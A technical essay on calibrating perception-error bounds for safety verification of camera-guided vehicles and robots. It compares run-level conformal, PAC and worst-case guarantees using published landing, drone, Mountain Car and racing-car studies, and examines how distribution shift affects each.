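The alternative is to score each run by its largest error at any step and calibrate on those scores. A 1% limit then requires only 99 runs, less than an hour and a half of driving, and the envelope is the largest error in any of them. As with single images, this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. Keeping the share of affected runs below 1% with 99.9% confidence requires 688 runs.

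The 99 runs contain 99,000 images but count as 99 observations. This is correct because a thousand images from one drive, all taken under the same low sun, provide little information about other drives.

A plain maximum has a drawback when errors vary in size over the run, because the worst step sets the bound for all the others. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore multiply the error R_t at each step by a weight w_t before taking the maximum:

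R = max( w_1 R_1, …, w_T R_T )

If R is at most C, the error at step t is at most C/w_t. An optimisation program uses one set of runs to choose weights that make C small, and a second set supplies the calibration scores. Cleaveland and colleagues tested this on forecasts rather than camera estimates, using the positions of simulated pedestrians over 20 steps and the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter over 25. They wanted 95% of runs to stay within the bounds. With the weighted score, an average of 95.6% of pedestrian runs and 95.3% of F-16 runs did so. Bounds calibrated step by step were wider and held in 99.5% and 99.3% of runs. The gain was greater for the pedestrians, whose errors had a longer tail. With 20 steps, the step-by-step method has to cover 99.75% of the errors at each step, so a long tail of large errors makes its bounds much wider.

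Researchers have since used the weighted score for other uncertain parts of the loop. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) apply it to errors in a learned model of the dynamics because they too consider a union bound over the steps too conservative.

### The auto-landing study

In the landing study by Li and colleagues, there is a large gap between the premise of the safety theorem and the evidence for that premise. Under the theorem, if every estimate conforms to the contract, the aircraft stays inside the computed reachable sets. These sets lie inside the safety requirement, a sequence of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

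Li and colleagues wanted a contract that at least 90% of estimates would satisfy, on average over a chosen distribution of aircraft states and lighting. They allowed a gap of one percentage point between the measured and the true share, with β = 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 34,000 samples for this, which they rounded up to 40,000. Of the sampled estimates, 92.4% satisfied the finished contract.

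If one estimate in ten fell outside the contract, a landing of 1,000 steps would have 100 violations on average. By the two limits from the union-bound calculation, between 10% and 100% of landings would have at least one violation. Every landing could therefore have a violation even if 90% of estimates satisfy the contract.

Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings, with starting points and lighting chosen at random from the approved ranges. Of about 30,000 estimates, 29,590 (98.6%) lay inside the contract. The other 410 are direct evidence that the theorem's premise is false for this system. One landing left the computed reachable set, which would have been impossible under the theorem if its premise held. All 30 met the safety requirement.

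These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The reachable sets allow for the worst permitted estimate at every step. Real estimates are seldom all wrong in the most harmful direction, so the aircraft can usually tolerate an estimate that falls outside the contract. There was also some margin between the reachable sets and the safety requirement, and the one landing that left the reachable sets stayed within that margin. The rise from 92.4% to 98.6% suggests that the contract fitted better along the flight paths than across the whole region of states from which the 40,000 samples came.

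The evidence that landings are safe thus comes from the 30 landings themselves. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%, and up to 14.9% of landings could leave the reachable sets. The contract analysis does not lower either figure, because nobody can derive a useful rate per landing from 90% conformance per image. To show that the failure rate is at most 1% at the same confidence, Li and colleagues would have needed 299 landings, all safe.

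The analysis was much better at finding dangerous conditions. The algorithm narrowed the lighting range 12 times before the proof succeeded, and eight of ten landings simulated in the rejected conditions violated the requirement. The algorithm also kept some conditions that an engineer might have excluded by hand. Dim ambient light was generally a problem, but the perception software worked reliably in some scenes where the sun made up for it.

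The per-image average is harder to interpret because of how their model treats lighting. Each landing has one fixed lighting condition, and the estimate depends only on that condition and the aircraft's state. Errors caused by the light therefore do not average out during a landing. An average conformance of 90% could mean that every landing has occasional violations, or that nine landings in ten have none and the tenth has them throughout. The 410 violations could be spread over all 30 landings, about 14 in each, or could all occur in one.

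### Whether the fitting data also certified the contract

Even the 90% figure has a flaw, because the algorithm uses the same samples to fit the contract and to certify it. It fits the centre of the contract by regression, then sets the radius so that the desired share of the samples falls inside. Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the contract is chosen independently of the samples used to certify it.

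I doubt that this changed the figure much, because a simple regression can adapt only slightly to 40,000 samples. Narrowing the lighting range also uses the data. The published algorithm draws new samples after each narrowing, but in a separate test Li and colleagues drew 80,000 samples once and deleted those from conditions with large errors. After six rounds, 62,638 samples remained, and the measured conformance had risen from 85.9% to 89.1%. Part of such a rise may be luck, because a condition can have larger errors than its neighbours in one set of samples but not in the next.

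If the true conformance is near 92.4%, the repair needs only about 1,500 fresh independent samples to show with 99.9% confidence that conformance exceeds 90%. The 30 test landings provide fresh estimates, but from only 30 independent flights. Even a properly certified 90% would fall just as far short of the theorem's requirement of conformance at every step.

In the same study's drone-racing system, the data fall further short of the premise. The drone flies through a series of gates and estimates its position with a particle filter, a program that maintains many guesses and keeps those that agree with the latest image. Li and colleagues found the perception so sensitive to conditions that they required only 70% conformance, with a gap of two percentage points and β = 1%. This took 5,756 samples, and the contract contained 72.4% of them. In 20 simulated flights, 93.6% of the estimates conformed,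 and every flight stayed inside the reachable sets. Outside the approved range of fog and light, 19 of 20 flights failed.

After twenty safe flights, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence. The filter also weakens the statistical argument. It combines the current image with earlier ones, so its error depends on the drone's route as well as its position. Li and colleagues responded by sampling along the planned route, which makes the samples more realistic. But if those samples include successive steps of the same flight, they are not independent, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

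### Isolated and persistent errors

The small car shows why a system can survive many violations or be destroyed by a few. One image in a thousand violates its 0.3 m envelope, with errors of up to 1.2 m. Suppose the car is at the edge of the 0.3 m band around the lane centre when the readings become wrong by 1.2 m, always in the direction that steers it outwards. After n such images its offset is

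1.2 − 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ

which gives 0.48, 0.62, 0.74, 0.83 and 0.91 m for the first five. One isolated violation therefore takes the car to at most 0.48 m, and it then drifts back. It takes five in a row to push it past the limit of 0.9 m.

If violations are independent, the probability that five particular images all violate the envelope is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. In a run of 1,000 images, a sequence of five violations could start at any of 996 images, so the probability that the car leaves the lane is about 10⁻¹² per run, even if every violation is as large and harmful as possible. Leaving the lane any other way takes at least six violations, which is even less likely.

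Now suppose the same violations come from glare, which lasts for 20 images and shifts every reading by 1.2 m to the same side. If the overall rate remains 0.001, one burst of glare occurs per 20,000 images, so about 5% of runs contain one. A burst makes the car leave the lane within eight images, wherever in the 0.3 m band the car was when the glare began.

| | Independent violations | Glare lasting 20 images |
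|---|---|---|
| Images that violate the envelope | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Runs with at least one violation | 63% | about 5% |
| Runs in which the car leaves the lane | about 1 in 10¹² | about 5% |

A test on randomly drawn images could not distinguish these two cars. A run-level bound does, but it ranks the safer car lower. It certifies about 95% of runs for the car with glare, which is exactly right, but only 37% for the other car, which is practically never in danger.

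An engineer who relies on the tiny probability in the first column has to justify assuming independence, and the evidence is against that assumption. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that standard tracking software assumes detections are independent from one time step to the next, although detections at nearby steps are highly correlated. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) gives the example of a car for which overestimating the distance to an obstacle in one frame makes an overestimate in the next more likely. The paper therefore recommends that engineers assume positive dependence unless they have strong arguments against it.

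Simulations confirm that the duration of detection gaps matters. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates a car following another vehicle that its perception system detects only some of the time. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. Even at low detection rates, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

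*The missing link* (2021) builds this point into a safety case, the structured argument that a manufacturer presents for a vehicle's safety. It defines hazards as sequences of misperceptions and uses a "linking expression" to bound the probability of each sequence in terms of errors in single frames. In its example, a car waiting to turn left repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, so it gets that vehicle's speed wrong and turns in front of it. The expression can differ between driving conditions because the relationship between the errors may differ. The expression itself needs evidence, which can come only from sequences of frames.

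For a loop as simple as the small car's, an engineer can choose a score that reflects how errors build up. The offset at step t is

x(t) = 0.8ᵗ x(0) − 0.2( v(t−1) + 0.8v(t−2) + 0.64v(t−3) + … )

The second term, the accumulated error, is the whole effect of perception on the car. The engineer can compute its largest size in each recorded run and calibrate on that instead of on the largest single error. If violations are isolated, the accumulated error stays below 0.48 m, and a car that starts within 0.3 m of the centre stays within 0.78 m. Under glare it exceeds 0.9 m, as it should. Calibrating on the accumulated error removes the penalty for harmless violations, but 99 runs still support a claim of only 1%, however safe the car is. There is no such formula for an aircraft with nonlinear dynamics, so the engineer would have to simulate its response to each recorded sequence of errors, which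 comes close to scoring the flights themselves.

### A separate envelope for each region

Perception errors often depend more on where the vehicle is than on how long it has been moving. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) use this to tighten run-level envelopes, dividing the state space into M regions and calibrating one envelope for each. A run's score in a region is its largest error there. If each envelope fails in at most a fraction α/M of runs, all M hold throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α.

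This is again a union bound, but over a handful of regions instead of hundreds or thousands of steps. With α = 5% and seven regions, each envelope may fail in 0.71% of runs, and at least 139 calibration runs are needed for a finite envelope. Separate bounds for each of 90 time steps would need at least 1,799 runs. The method also needs no assumption about how violations cluster, because twenty bad images in a region give the same score as one.

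A verifier then computes reachable sets, using the envelope of each state's region. Waite and colleagues prove that a run stays inside these sets with probability at least 1 − α, because it can leave them only after an error exceeds its envelope. The reasoning is the same as in the landing study, but here calibration on whole runs does support the premise about the errors, provided the runs are independent and come from the same controller the vehicle will use.

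The best regions keep the reachable sets small, but computing reachable sets for every candidate would take too long. Waite and colleagues instead minimise a sum of the envelopes over the data points, with more weight on regions that the system visits often and on early steps, since an early error has longer to grow. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions so far, searches for the region boundaries. The search uses different runs from those that calibrate the envelopes, so the method avoids the double use of data in the landing contract.

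Waite and colleagues tested their method on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. A neural network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image, and the simulator supplies the true velocity. They blurred the images, which made the errors much larger in some positions than in others. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 for calibration and 2,000 for testing.

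For comparison, they calibrated envelopes that vary by time step, using the weighted score of Cleaveland and colleagues. The widest reachable set then covered 0.225 units of position on a track 1.8 units long. Seven optimised regions reduced this to 0.115, but the computation took five times as long. Two regions gave 0.456, which is worse than the time-based method, and seven regions of equal size gave 0.203, which is only slightly better.

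### Sharing out the risk and merging the branches

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method so that regions can divide several state variables at once and the total risk α need not be shared equally among them. The algorithm can give a larger share to a region with a long tail of errors, which shrinks its envelope, and a smaller share to a region with uniformly small errors, whose envelope grows only slightly. The proof requires only that the shares add up to α.

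The third change limits computing time. When a reachable set overlaps two regions, the verifier must follow each part separately, with its own envelope. These branches split again at later boundaries, and their number can grow exponentially. Geng and colleagues cap the number of branches. If a step produces more, the verifier groups those whose centres are close together and encloses each group in a single set. This set contains everything in the group, so the proof remains valid, but the set also contains states that no branch could reach.

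The second system is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. A neural network and a particle filter estimate the car's heading and its distance from a reference path, and the controller steers fully left or fully right depending on the sign of the sum of these two estimates. When the sign is uncertain, the verifier has to follow both steering commands. The simulated runs last 50 steps, or five seconds.

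The table compares the region-based envelopes that gave the smallest total reachable sets with the best time-based ones. Sizes are summed over all steps, in units of position for Mountain Car and square metres for the racing car. The target in each case was 95% of runs.

| System | Envelopes | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs inside the envelopes | Hours of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
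| Mountain Car | 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 |
| Mountain Car | By time step | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.456 | 97.5% | 213 |
| Racing car | By time step | 2.469 | 94.6% | 196 |

On Mountain Car, the regions reduced the total size of the sets by about a fifth. Their advantage in the widest set was smaller than in the earlier paper because Geng and colleagues gave the time-based method more runs for choosing its weights, which shrank its widest set to 0.177. Unequal shares made almost no difference with seven regions.

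On the racing car the sizes are practically equal, but the regions help near the walls, where the proof guarantees a clearance of 20.95 cm, against 19.99 cm for the best time-based result. Their envelopes also held in more test runs than required. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the union bound over regions, which suggests that combining the regions in a better way could tighten the envelopes.

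For the racing car, merging more branches shortens the computation but can reduce the guaranteed clearance. With a limit of 25 branches, the computation takes 49 hours and the guaranteed clearance is 8.99 cm. With a limit of 100, it takes 109 hours and the clearance is 20.95 cm. Raising the limit to 500 takes 336 hours and reduces the total size further, but does not increase the clearance, because the car passes closest to the wall before there are many branches.

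Geng and colleagues tried up to 12 versions of the regions on each system and then picked the smallest reachable sets, which slightly weakens the conformal guarantee. The 2,000 test runs make up for this because they weren't used for fitting or calibration. For the Mountain Car result in the table, 95.2% of the test runs stayed inside the envelopes. With 99.9% confidence, the exact binomial bound implies that at most about 6.5% of future runs will leave the envelopes.

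A 5% risk per corner is still far too high for a vehicle on a road. After 20 corners, the union bound on the risk reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. Reducing the risk to 0.1% per corner, shared equally among nine regions, would take at least 8,999 calibration runs. The envelopes would also be wider, so the reachable sets might touch the wall.

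## What the sampling assumptions require and how they fail

A statistical bound on perception error applies to a vehicle in operation only if the images it will capture come from the same source as the sample. Images are independent and identically distributed if one fixed distribution produces all of them and no image carries information about another. Sampled and future images are exchangeable if every ordering of them all is equally probable. Exchangeability is the weaker condition, but successive images from one drive still violate it.

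Shuffling recorded images doesn't make them representative of a new drive. Suppose an engineer records 50 drives, shuffles the images and calibrates an envelope on half of them. The bound then holds for the other half, which comes from the same 50 drives, but it may not hold for a customer's drive, which has its own light and road surface. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) lists both causes of failure: dependence between data points, and a distribution that drifts over time.

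### What one sample is

When a claim is about runs, each complete run counts as one draw. The same reasoning applies to larger units. If one prototype took all the images, the data contain a single draw from the distribution of cameras, so they can't show how the module will behave with the cameras in other cars. A month of driving in one city is also a single draw of city and season.

Someone also has to choose the distribution. Li and colleagues sampled a chosen range of conditions for the landing study and a planned route for the drone race, while Geng and colleagues recorded complete runs. These choices can give very different violation rates for the same module. For example, if the small car's module violates its envelope on 1% of images taken more than 0.6 m from the lane centre and never closer in, its overall violation rate depends on the share of images taken beyond 0.6 m.

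- Sampling uniformly across the lane, which extends 0.9 m to each side, gives a rate of 0.33%, because a third of the offsets are beyond 0.6 m.
- Sampling along the centreline gives zero.
- Sampling from real operation, in which one image in 1,000 comes from beyond 0.6 m, gives 0.001%.

All three rates are correct, but none applies to a car that a gust has just pushed to 0.7 m, where the rate is 1%.

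To support a claim about operation, the engineer needs data from operation. But uniform samples are still useful, because they limit the violation rate for other ways of driving. If the car is at most c times as likely to be near any given offset as a uniform sample is, its violation rate is at most c times the rate under uniform sampling. A car whose offsets are spread evenly over the middle 30 cm of the lane has c = 6. Centreline data give no such limit, because they include nothing from the rest of the lane.

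Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* that an engineer can in theory choose the distribution of initial states freely, but in practice the available data determine it.

### Average and conditional coverage

Even a perfectly representative sample supports only a claim about the average violation rate. Suppose 1% of images show a low sun, and the module violates its envelope on 10% of those and on no others. The overall rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so it is true that the module stays within its envelope on 99.9% of images. But a car that drives into a low sun and processes 20 images a second averages two violations a second.

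Statisticians distinguish marginal coverage, the overall figure, from conditional coverage, the figure for a given condition. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can guarantee useful conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose a method returns an envelope of 0.3 m for a sun altitude of 10°. A second world is the same except when the sun is within a millionth of a degree of that altitude, where the error is 5 m. A sample of any practical size will almost certainly contain no image from this narrow band, so the method receives the same data and returns 0.3 m in both worlds. To cover the error in the second world,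 it would have to return at least 5 m in both, and the same argument works for 50 m or 500 m. Barber and colleagues state the result as a requirement that any method with this guarantee produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every value of a continuous condition.

The argument fails if the error is known to change smoothly with the sun's altitude, because images from nearby altitudes then carry information about the error at 10°. Dean, Matni and colleagues make this type of assumption when they limit how fast the error can change with the state. If the condition specifies the state and everything else that affects the image, the error is a single number that is either inside the envelope or outside it, so guaranteeing coverage in every such condition amounts to proving a worst-case bound.

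An engineer could instead require a violation rate of at most ε only in groups that make up at least a share δ of all images. Limiting the overall rate to εδ is enough, because even if all the violations fall in one such group, its rate is at most ε. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the overall rate must be at most 0.00001. Showing this takes about 690,800 images, by the same calculation used earlier for whole runs. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does much better if the guarantee must hold for every such group and every distribution. In this example, when conditions vary continuously, the average length of the intervals must be at least 99.9% of the shortest possible average for intervals that cover 99.999% of cases. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), a more recent paper, still describes such results as fundamental limits.

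These results still allow the engineer to calibrate a separate envelope for each group named in advance, such as low sun, other daylight and night. Each envelope again requires 6,905 images from its group for a rate of 0.001 with 99.9% confidence. Collecting that many low-sun images through random driving would take about 690,500 images in total, nearly as many as the single strict bound requires. Driving specifically when the sun is low avoids most of that collection, but the images must still be typical of low sun in operation. Separate envelopes also let the engineer apply the wider one only in low sun.

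Violations can still cluster within a named group. If 1% of low-sun images show a wet road, the module may violate its low-sun envelope on 10% of those images and still meet a limit of 0.001 for low sun as a whole. The engineer can add a group for wet roads in low sun, but each new group needs its own data.

Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues give each case the widest envelope of any group that contains it. This works well if the family of groups has a low Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension compared with the amount of data. The dimension is the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every subset. For groups of the form "all cases within some distance of a given case", it is one more than the number of measured quantities. It is 4 if the engineer measures distance by sun altitude, offset and speed, but 393,217 if the engineer measures it by the pixel values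 of LaneNet's colour images. With fewer than about 197,000 images, a method that guarantees coverage for every such group of images does no better than the trivial method, at least for distributions that spread continuously over pixel space. Coverage by group is therefore practical for a few named conditions, but not for every group of similar images.

### How the controller changes the data

A controller influences where the camera takes the next image. If engineers change the controller, the vehicle visits different states, and data gathered with the old controller no longer represent operation. Calibration can itself cause this change. If a barrier controller subtracts an error bound from its safety margin, raising the bound from 0.3 m to 0.6 m changes how the vehicle drives, so the camera no longer takes the images from which the engineers derived the 0.6 m bound. Geng and colleagues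 avoid this problem in their racing-car proof because they use the envelope only to prove safety and leave the controller unchanged.

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) dealt with this problem by making the bound independent of the controller. Their four-legged robot walks through rooms full of chairs, and a pre-trained network draws boxes around the chairs it detects. They treat each room as one sample. A room's score is the smallest amount by which the boxes must grow to contain every chair, whichever position the robot views the room from. The score therefore already accounts for other positions that a new controller may lead the robot to.

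For a target of 85% of rooms, the boxes had to grow by 0.73 m. A comparison method that averaged over positions as well as rooms enlarged them by only 0.02 m. In 30 real room layouts, the robot with the averaged bound misdetected free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. With the larger bound, it was safe in 90% of trials. The robot could still find a way through because it treats a place as occupied only if every view so far has marked it occupied, so the enlarged boxes shrink quickly as it walks.

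Three failures in 30 trials are compatible with the 85% target but don't show that the system meets it, because the failure rate could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. Dixit and colleagues calibrated the system in simulation, which adds the assumption that simulated rooms represent real ones. They also checked only a fixed set of positions in each room, since checking all of them is infeasible.

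A bound that covers every position can be very wide, and later work instead limits how much a change of controller can matter. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) give an example of how badly things can go without such a limit. It concerns errors in a dynamics model, but the error bound enters the controller in the same way as a perception bound would. A state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. In the model, a command u changes x at the rate u, but x actually changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, so every command has the opposite effect to the one intended.

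The engineers collect data in 2-second runs with a constant command of −0.3. The state x rises, every run is safe, and the model's error stays below about 1.34 in 90% of runs. They then use 1.34 as the error bound in a robust barrier controller, which requires a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x to protect against an error of that size. This command is positive, so it drives x down through zero. Every run is now unsafe, and the model's error exceeds 1.34 in all of them.

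The remedy is to work in rounds. In each round, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues run the current controller, which uses an error bound r, and compute a new bound q from the fresh data. They then choose the next bound r′ to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

where κ limits how much the error can grow when the controller's bound changes by one unit. Suppose the small car's controller uses 0.6 m, the fresh data support 0.3 m, and κ is 0.3. The smallest permitted new bound is then 0.37 m, and the next round of data may allow a further reduction.

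They tested this on a simulated robot in a maze with 17 obstacles, aiming for an error bound that held in 90% of runs. When they kept the bound from the first round, it held in only 66.8% of runs. Recalibrating in every round without the extra term raised this to 87.2%, and the full method reached 99.8%. The robot stayed safe in every run with all three methods, so the experiment shows that the bound can fail after a change of controller, but not that the full method prevents accidents.

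The drop was larger in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with a simulated pedestrian who reacts to a car. A bound on the pedestrian's movement, calibrated on a pedestrian who did not react to the car, held in almost no runs once the pedestrian reacted. The round-by-round method met its 90% target but needed a safety radius of about 0.78 instead of 0.54.

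The argument depends on κ. To calculate it, the engineers need Lipschitz constants for the system, its model and its controller, and the calculated value grows exponentially with the length of the run. The update formula requires κ to be below 1, and the proof that the bounds settle requires it to be below 1/3. For a perception module, κ would also depend on how fast the error can change with position, a constant that Dean, Matni and colleagues could not determine from samples. The engineers can estimate κ from data with some loss of confidence, but this also requires smoothness assumptions.

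Two other approaches need similar conditions. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the state space into regions. If a region is small and the error varies smoothly, it makes little difference where in the region a new controller takes the vehicle. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin at which the data stop changing, so that the controller produces the same distribution the engineers used to calculate the margin.

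### Changes from outside

Weather, a new city or an ageing sensor can change the images even if the controller stays the same. A simple bound limits the damage. Let P be the distribution of the sample and Q the distribution in operation. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the standard definition of the total variation distance ρ between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event. "The error leaves the envelope" is one such event, so

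Q(violation) ≤ P(violation) + ρ

The same holds for conformal guarantees. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift of ρ lowers guaranteed coverage from 1 − α to no less than 1 − α − ρ. This bound holds both on average and with a stated confidence over the draw of the calibration data.

With a violation rate of 0.001 and a distance of 0.01, the rate in operation can reach 0.011, eleven times as high. At 20 images a second, the small car would then have a violation every 4.5 seconds instead of every 50. A distance of 0.01 arises if only 1% of images now come through a dirty lens, a condition that the sample did not contain. If all of those images violate the envelope, the rate is almost exactly 0.011. Reducing the rate in the sample from 0.001 to 0.0001 would take ten times as much data and lower this limit only to 0.0101.

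A claim about runs requires the distance between distributions of runs. If dirt affects 1% of drives from beginning to end, that distance is still 0.01. If dirt affects 1% of images at random, nearly every run of 1,000 images contains at least one dirty image, and the distance is close to 1.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose one camera pixel fails and is always black, though it was never black in the sample. That pixel distinguishes every new image from every old one, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1 and the bound is useless, although the network's estimates may hardly change. Barber and colleagues show that comparing the distributions of errors instead of images is enough, and that this distance is never larger. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) goes further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov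 distance, the largest difference between the two probabilities that the error is below any given value. In one of its examples, the bound based on total variation guarantees no coverage, while the one based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance still supports a 90% interval. But to measure these smaller distances, the engineer needs the true states for images from the new conditions.

Sampling doesn't help against an adversary who has studied the network and can choose the images on which it fails. Adversarially robust conformal prediction, on which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues base their method, assumes a limit on how much an attack can increase the error and adds this amount to the envelope. That limit is itself a worst-case bound, which a verifier may be able to supply for small changes to pixels. In the earlier example of lane markings repainted 1.8 m to one side, the limit would be too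 large to be useful.

### Weights and shift budgets

If engineers know how the distribution has changed, they can reweight the calibration data. Suppose 1% of the sample images have low sun, and the vehicle will meet 10% in winter. Each low-sun image then gets a weight of 10, and every other image a weight of about 0.91. If the module violates its envelope on 10% of low-sun images and no others, reweighting raises the estimated violation rate from 0.1% to 1%. This is the correct rate for winter if low-sun images in winter differ from those in the sample only in how common they are.

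Engineers can use a clock, a map and weather records to check how often a few measured conditions occur, without knowing the vehicle's true state. Weights for whole images are much harder to obtain, because they require the ratio of two probability densities over hundreds of thousands of pixel values. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the limited use of conformal methods under distribution shift to the difficulty of evaluating such quantities.

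Another option is to give recent data more weight without modelling the change. Barber and colleagues tested this on records of electricity use in Australia. Ordinary conformal intervals fell far below their 90% coverage target for a long period, while the weighted intervals stayed close to it. But weighting can leave too little data to bound rare violations. A 0.1% bound on the violation probability needs weights that add up to at least 999. If each image counts 1% less than the one after it, the weights add up to at most 99, and the only valid envelope is infinite. The method also needs the true values for recent data, which become available in electricity forecasting but not for a car's offset on the road.

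Distributionally robust methods instead assume a limit, called the shift budget, on how far the distribution in operation can be from the sampled one, and widen the envelope to cover every distribution within that limit. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *When Environments Shift* for a robot that plans its path among other moving agents. They assume that conditions depend on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density or road visibility. A generative model produces synthetic calibration data for the currently observed value, and the budget covers the difference between the synthetic and real data.

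The budget for distribution shift can be measured in two ways. An f-divergence compares how probable each outcome is under the sampling and deployment distributions. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance lets every error change by a small amount and a small share of the errors take arbitrary values. That share must be smaller than the violation rate the engineer wants to guarantee. If 1% of errors may be arbitrarily large, no finite envelope can guarantee a rate of 0.1%. To guarantee 0.1% with a budget of 0.05%, the engineer has to show a rate of at most 0.05% under the sampling distribution, which takes about 13,800 images without a violation instead of the 6,905 needed when there is no shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) also notes that the assumed shift restricts the possible combinations of sample size and failure probability.

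The engineer still has to justify the budget for distribution shift. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the densities, and looks for other ways to limit the loss of coverage. Comparing the distributions of perception errors avoids the high dimension of images. But even if the engineer knows the old distribution exactly, the standard calculation requires about 3.8 million independent new images with known true states to measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to within 0.001 with 99.9% confidence. With only 6,905 such images and no violations, the engineer could directly certify a violation rate of at most 0.1% in the new conditions, with the same confidence, and would not need a budget.

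A budget is therefore most useful where no new data exist yet, but there it has to be based on something else, such as a manufacturer's limit on sensor drift. With the method of Rahaman and colleagues, the engineer can compare synthetic and real data at values of traffic density or visibility already encountered. For other values, the engineer has to assume that the generator is at least as accurate.

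### Which premise can be tested

A statistical bound requires operating conditions to match those of the sample, and a worst-case bound requires real images to lie inside the input model. Neither assumption can be proved, because both concern images that nobody has taken yet, but different changes cause each one to fail.

| Change | Statistical bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| New controller, same region of states | Can fail | Still holds |
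| Low sun becomes more common | Can fail, unless calibrated for low sun separately | Still holds if the model includes low sun |
| Dirt on the lens | Can fail | Can fail if the model omits dirt |
| Repainted lane markings | Can fail | Can fail if the model omits them |

A worst-case bound doesn't depend on how often each condition occurs. This is an advantage in a closed loop, because the controller or the season can change those frequencies without invalidating the bound, as long as the conditions stay inside the model. A probabilistic bound, however, weakens only slightly when its statistical premise is slightly false, because a distance of 0.0001 between the assumed and actual distributions adds at most 0.0001 to the violation rate. With a worst-case bound, one type of image missing from the model can cause an error of any size, and the proof doesn't limit how often this happens.

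The premise behind a worst-case bound is easier to refute than the premise behind a statistical envelope. A single real image with an error above the bound shows that the model left something out, provided that the vehicle was in the region the proof covers. A statistical envelope allows for some violations, so one violation doesn't refute it, and engineers have to count them. Suppose they check 1,000 independent images and raise the alarm at six or more violations. If the true rate is still 0.001, fewer than one in a thousand such checks will raise a false alarm. If the rate has risen to 0.011, the check detects the rise about 96% of the time. Detecting a rise to only 0.002 with 90% probability and the same limit on false alarms takes about 28,000 images.

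In practice the engineers would count runs instead of images. If the claim is that at most 1% of runs contain a violation, checking 100 runs can detect a rise to 11% with about the same reliability. At 50 seconds a run, the check takes 83 minutes of driving, and at the 11% rate about 11 of the runs will contain a violation.

All of these checks require the true state, which an ordinary vehicle can't measure. Barber and colleagues mention sequential tests that look for departures from exchangeability as data arrive. Engineers could apply such tests to the images alone, but the tests would then detect changes in the images rather than in the error, so they would flag a harmless dead pixel and could miss repainted markings.

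The time it takes to notice a breach therefore depends mainly on how often the vehicle drives with reference equipment. A car that makes one such run a week needs almost two years to collect 100 runs. A fleet of 100 cars can collect them in a week, which is fast enough to detect a change that affects the whole fleet, such as the arrival of winter. A deteriorated lens on a single car will hardly change the fleet's results, and that car still provides only one run a week.

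## What safety claim each kind of bound supports

A safety analysis ends with a claim that someone has to sign, such as "this aircraft lands safely at least 99% of the time, with 99.9% confidence". Readers easily take such a claim to mean more than the analysis has shown. Worst-case, PAC, conformal and Bayesian analyses support four different claims, and the differences matter even when the numbers are the same.

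### The four claims in exact form

Consider an aircraft that lands by camera, so that one run is one landing. Let X₀ be the approved starting states, r(t) the camera reading at step t, and I(x) the input model. The worst-case claim is:

for every x(0) in X₀: if r(t) is in I(x(t)) at every step, then x(t) is safe at every step

Every landing from an approved starting state is safe, provided the camera never produces an image outside the model. The claim contains no probability, so it applies to each landing separately.

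The PAC and conformal claims start from a set of recorded landings, D, and an envelope that the engineers fit to it. Let p(D) be the probability that a new landing leaves this envelope at some step. If the envelope is tight enough to prove a landing safe, the probability of an unsafe landing is at most p(D). The PAC claim is:

P over D ( p(D) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − β

With confidence 1 − β over the data, a random new landing is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The conformal claim has only one probability, which covers the data and the new landing together:

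P over D and the new landing ( the landing leaves the envelope fitted to D ) ≤ ε

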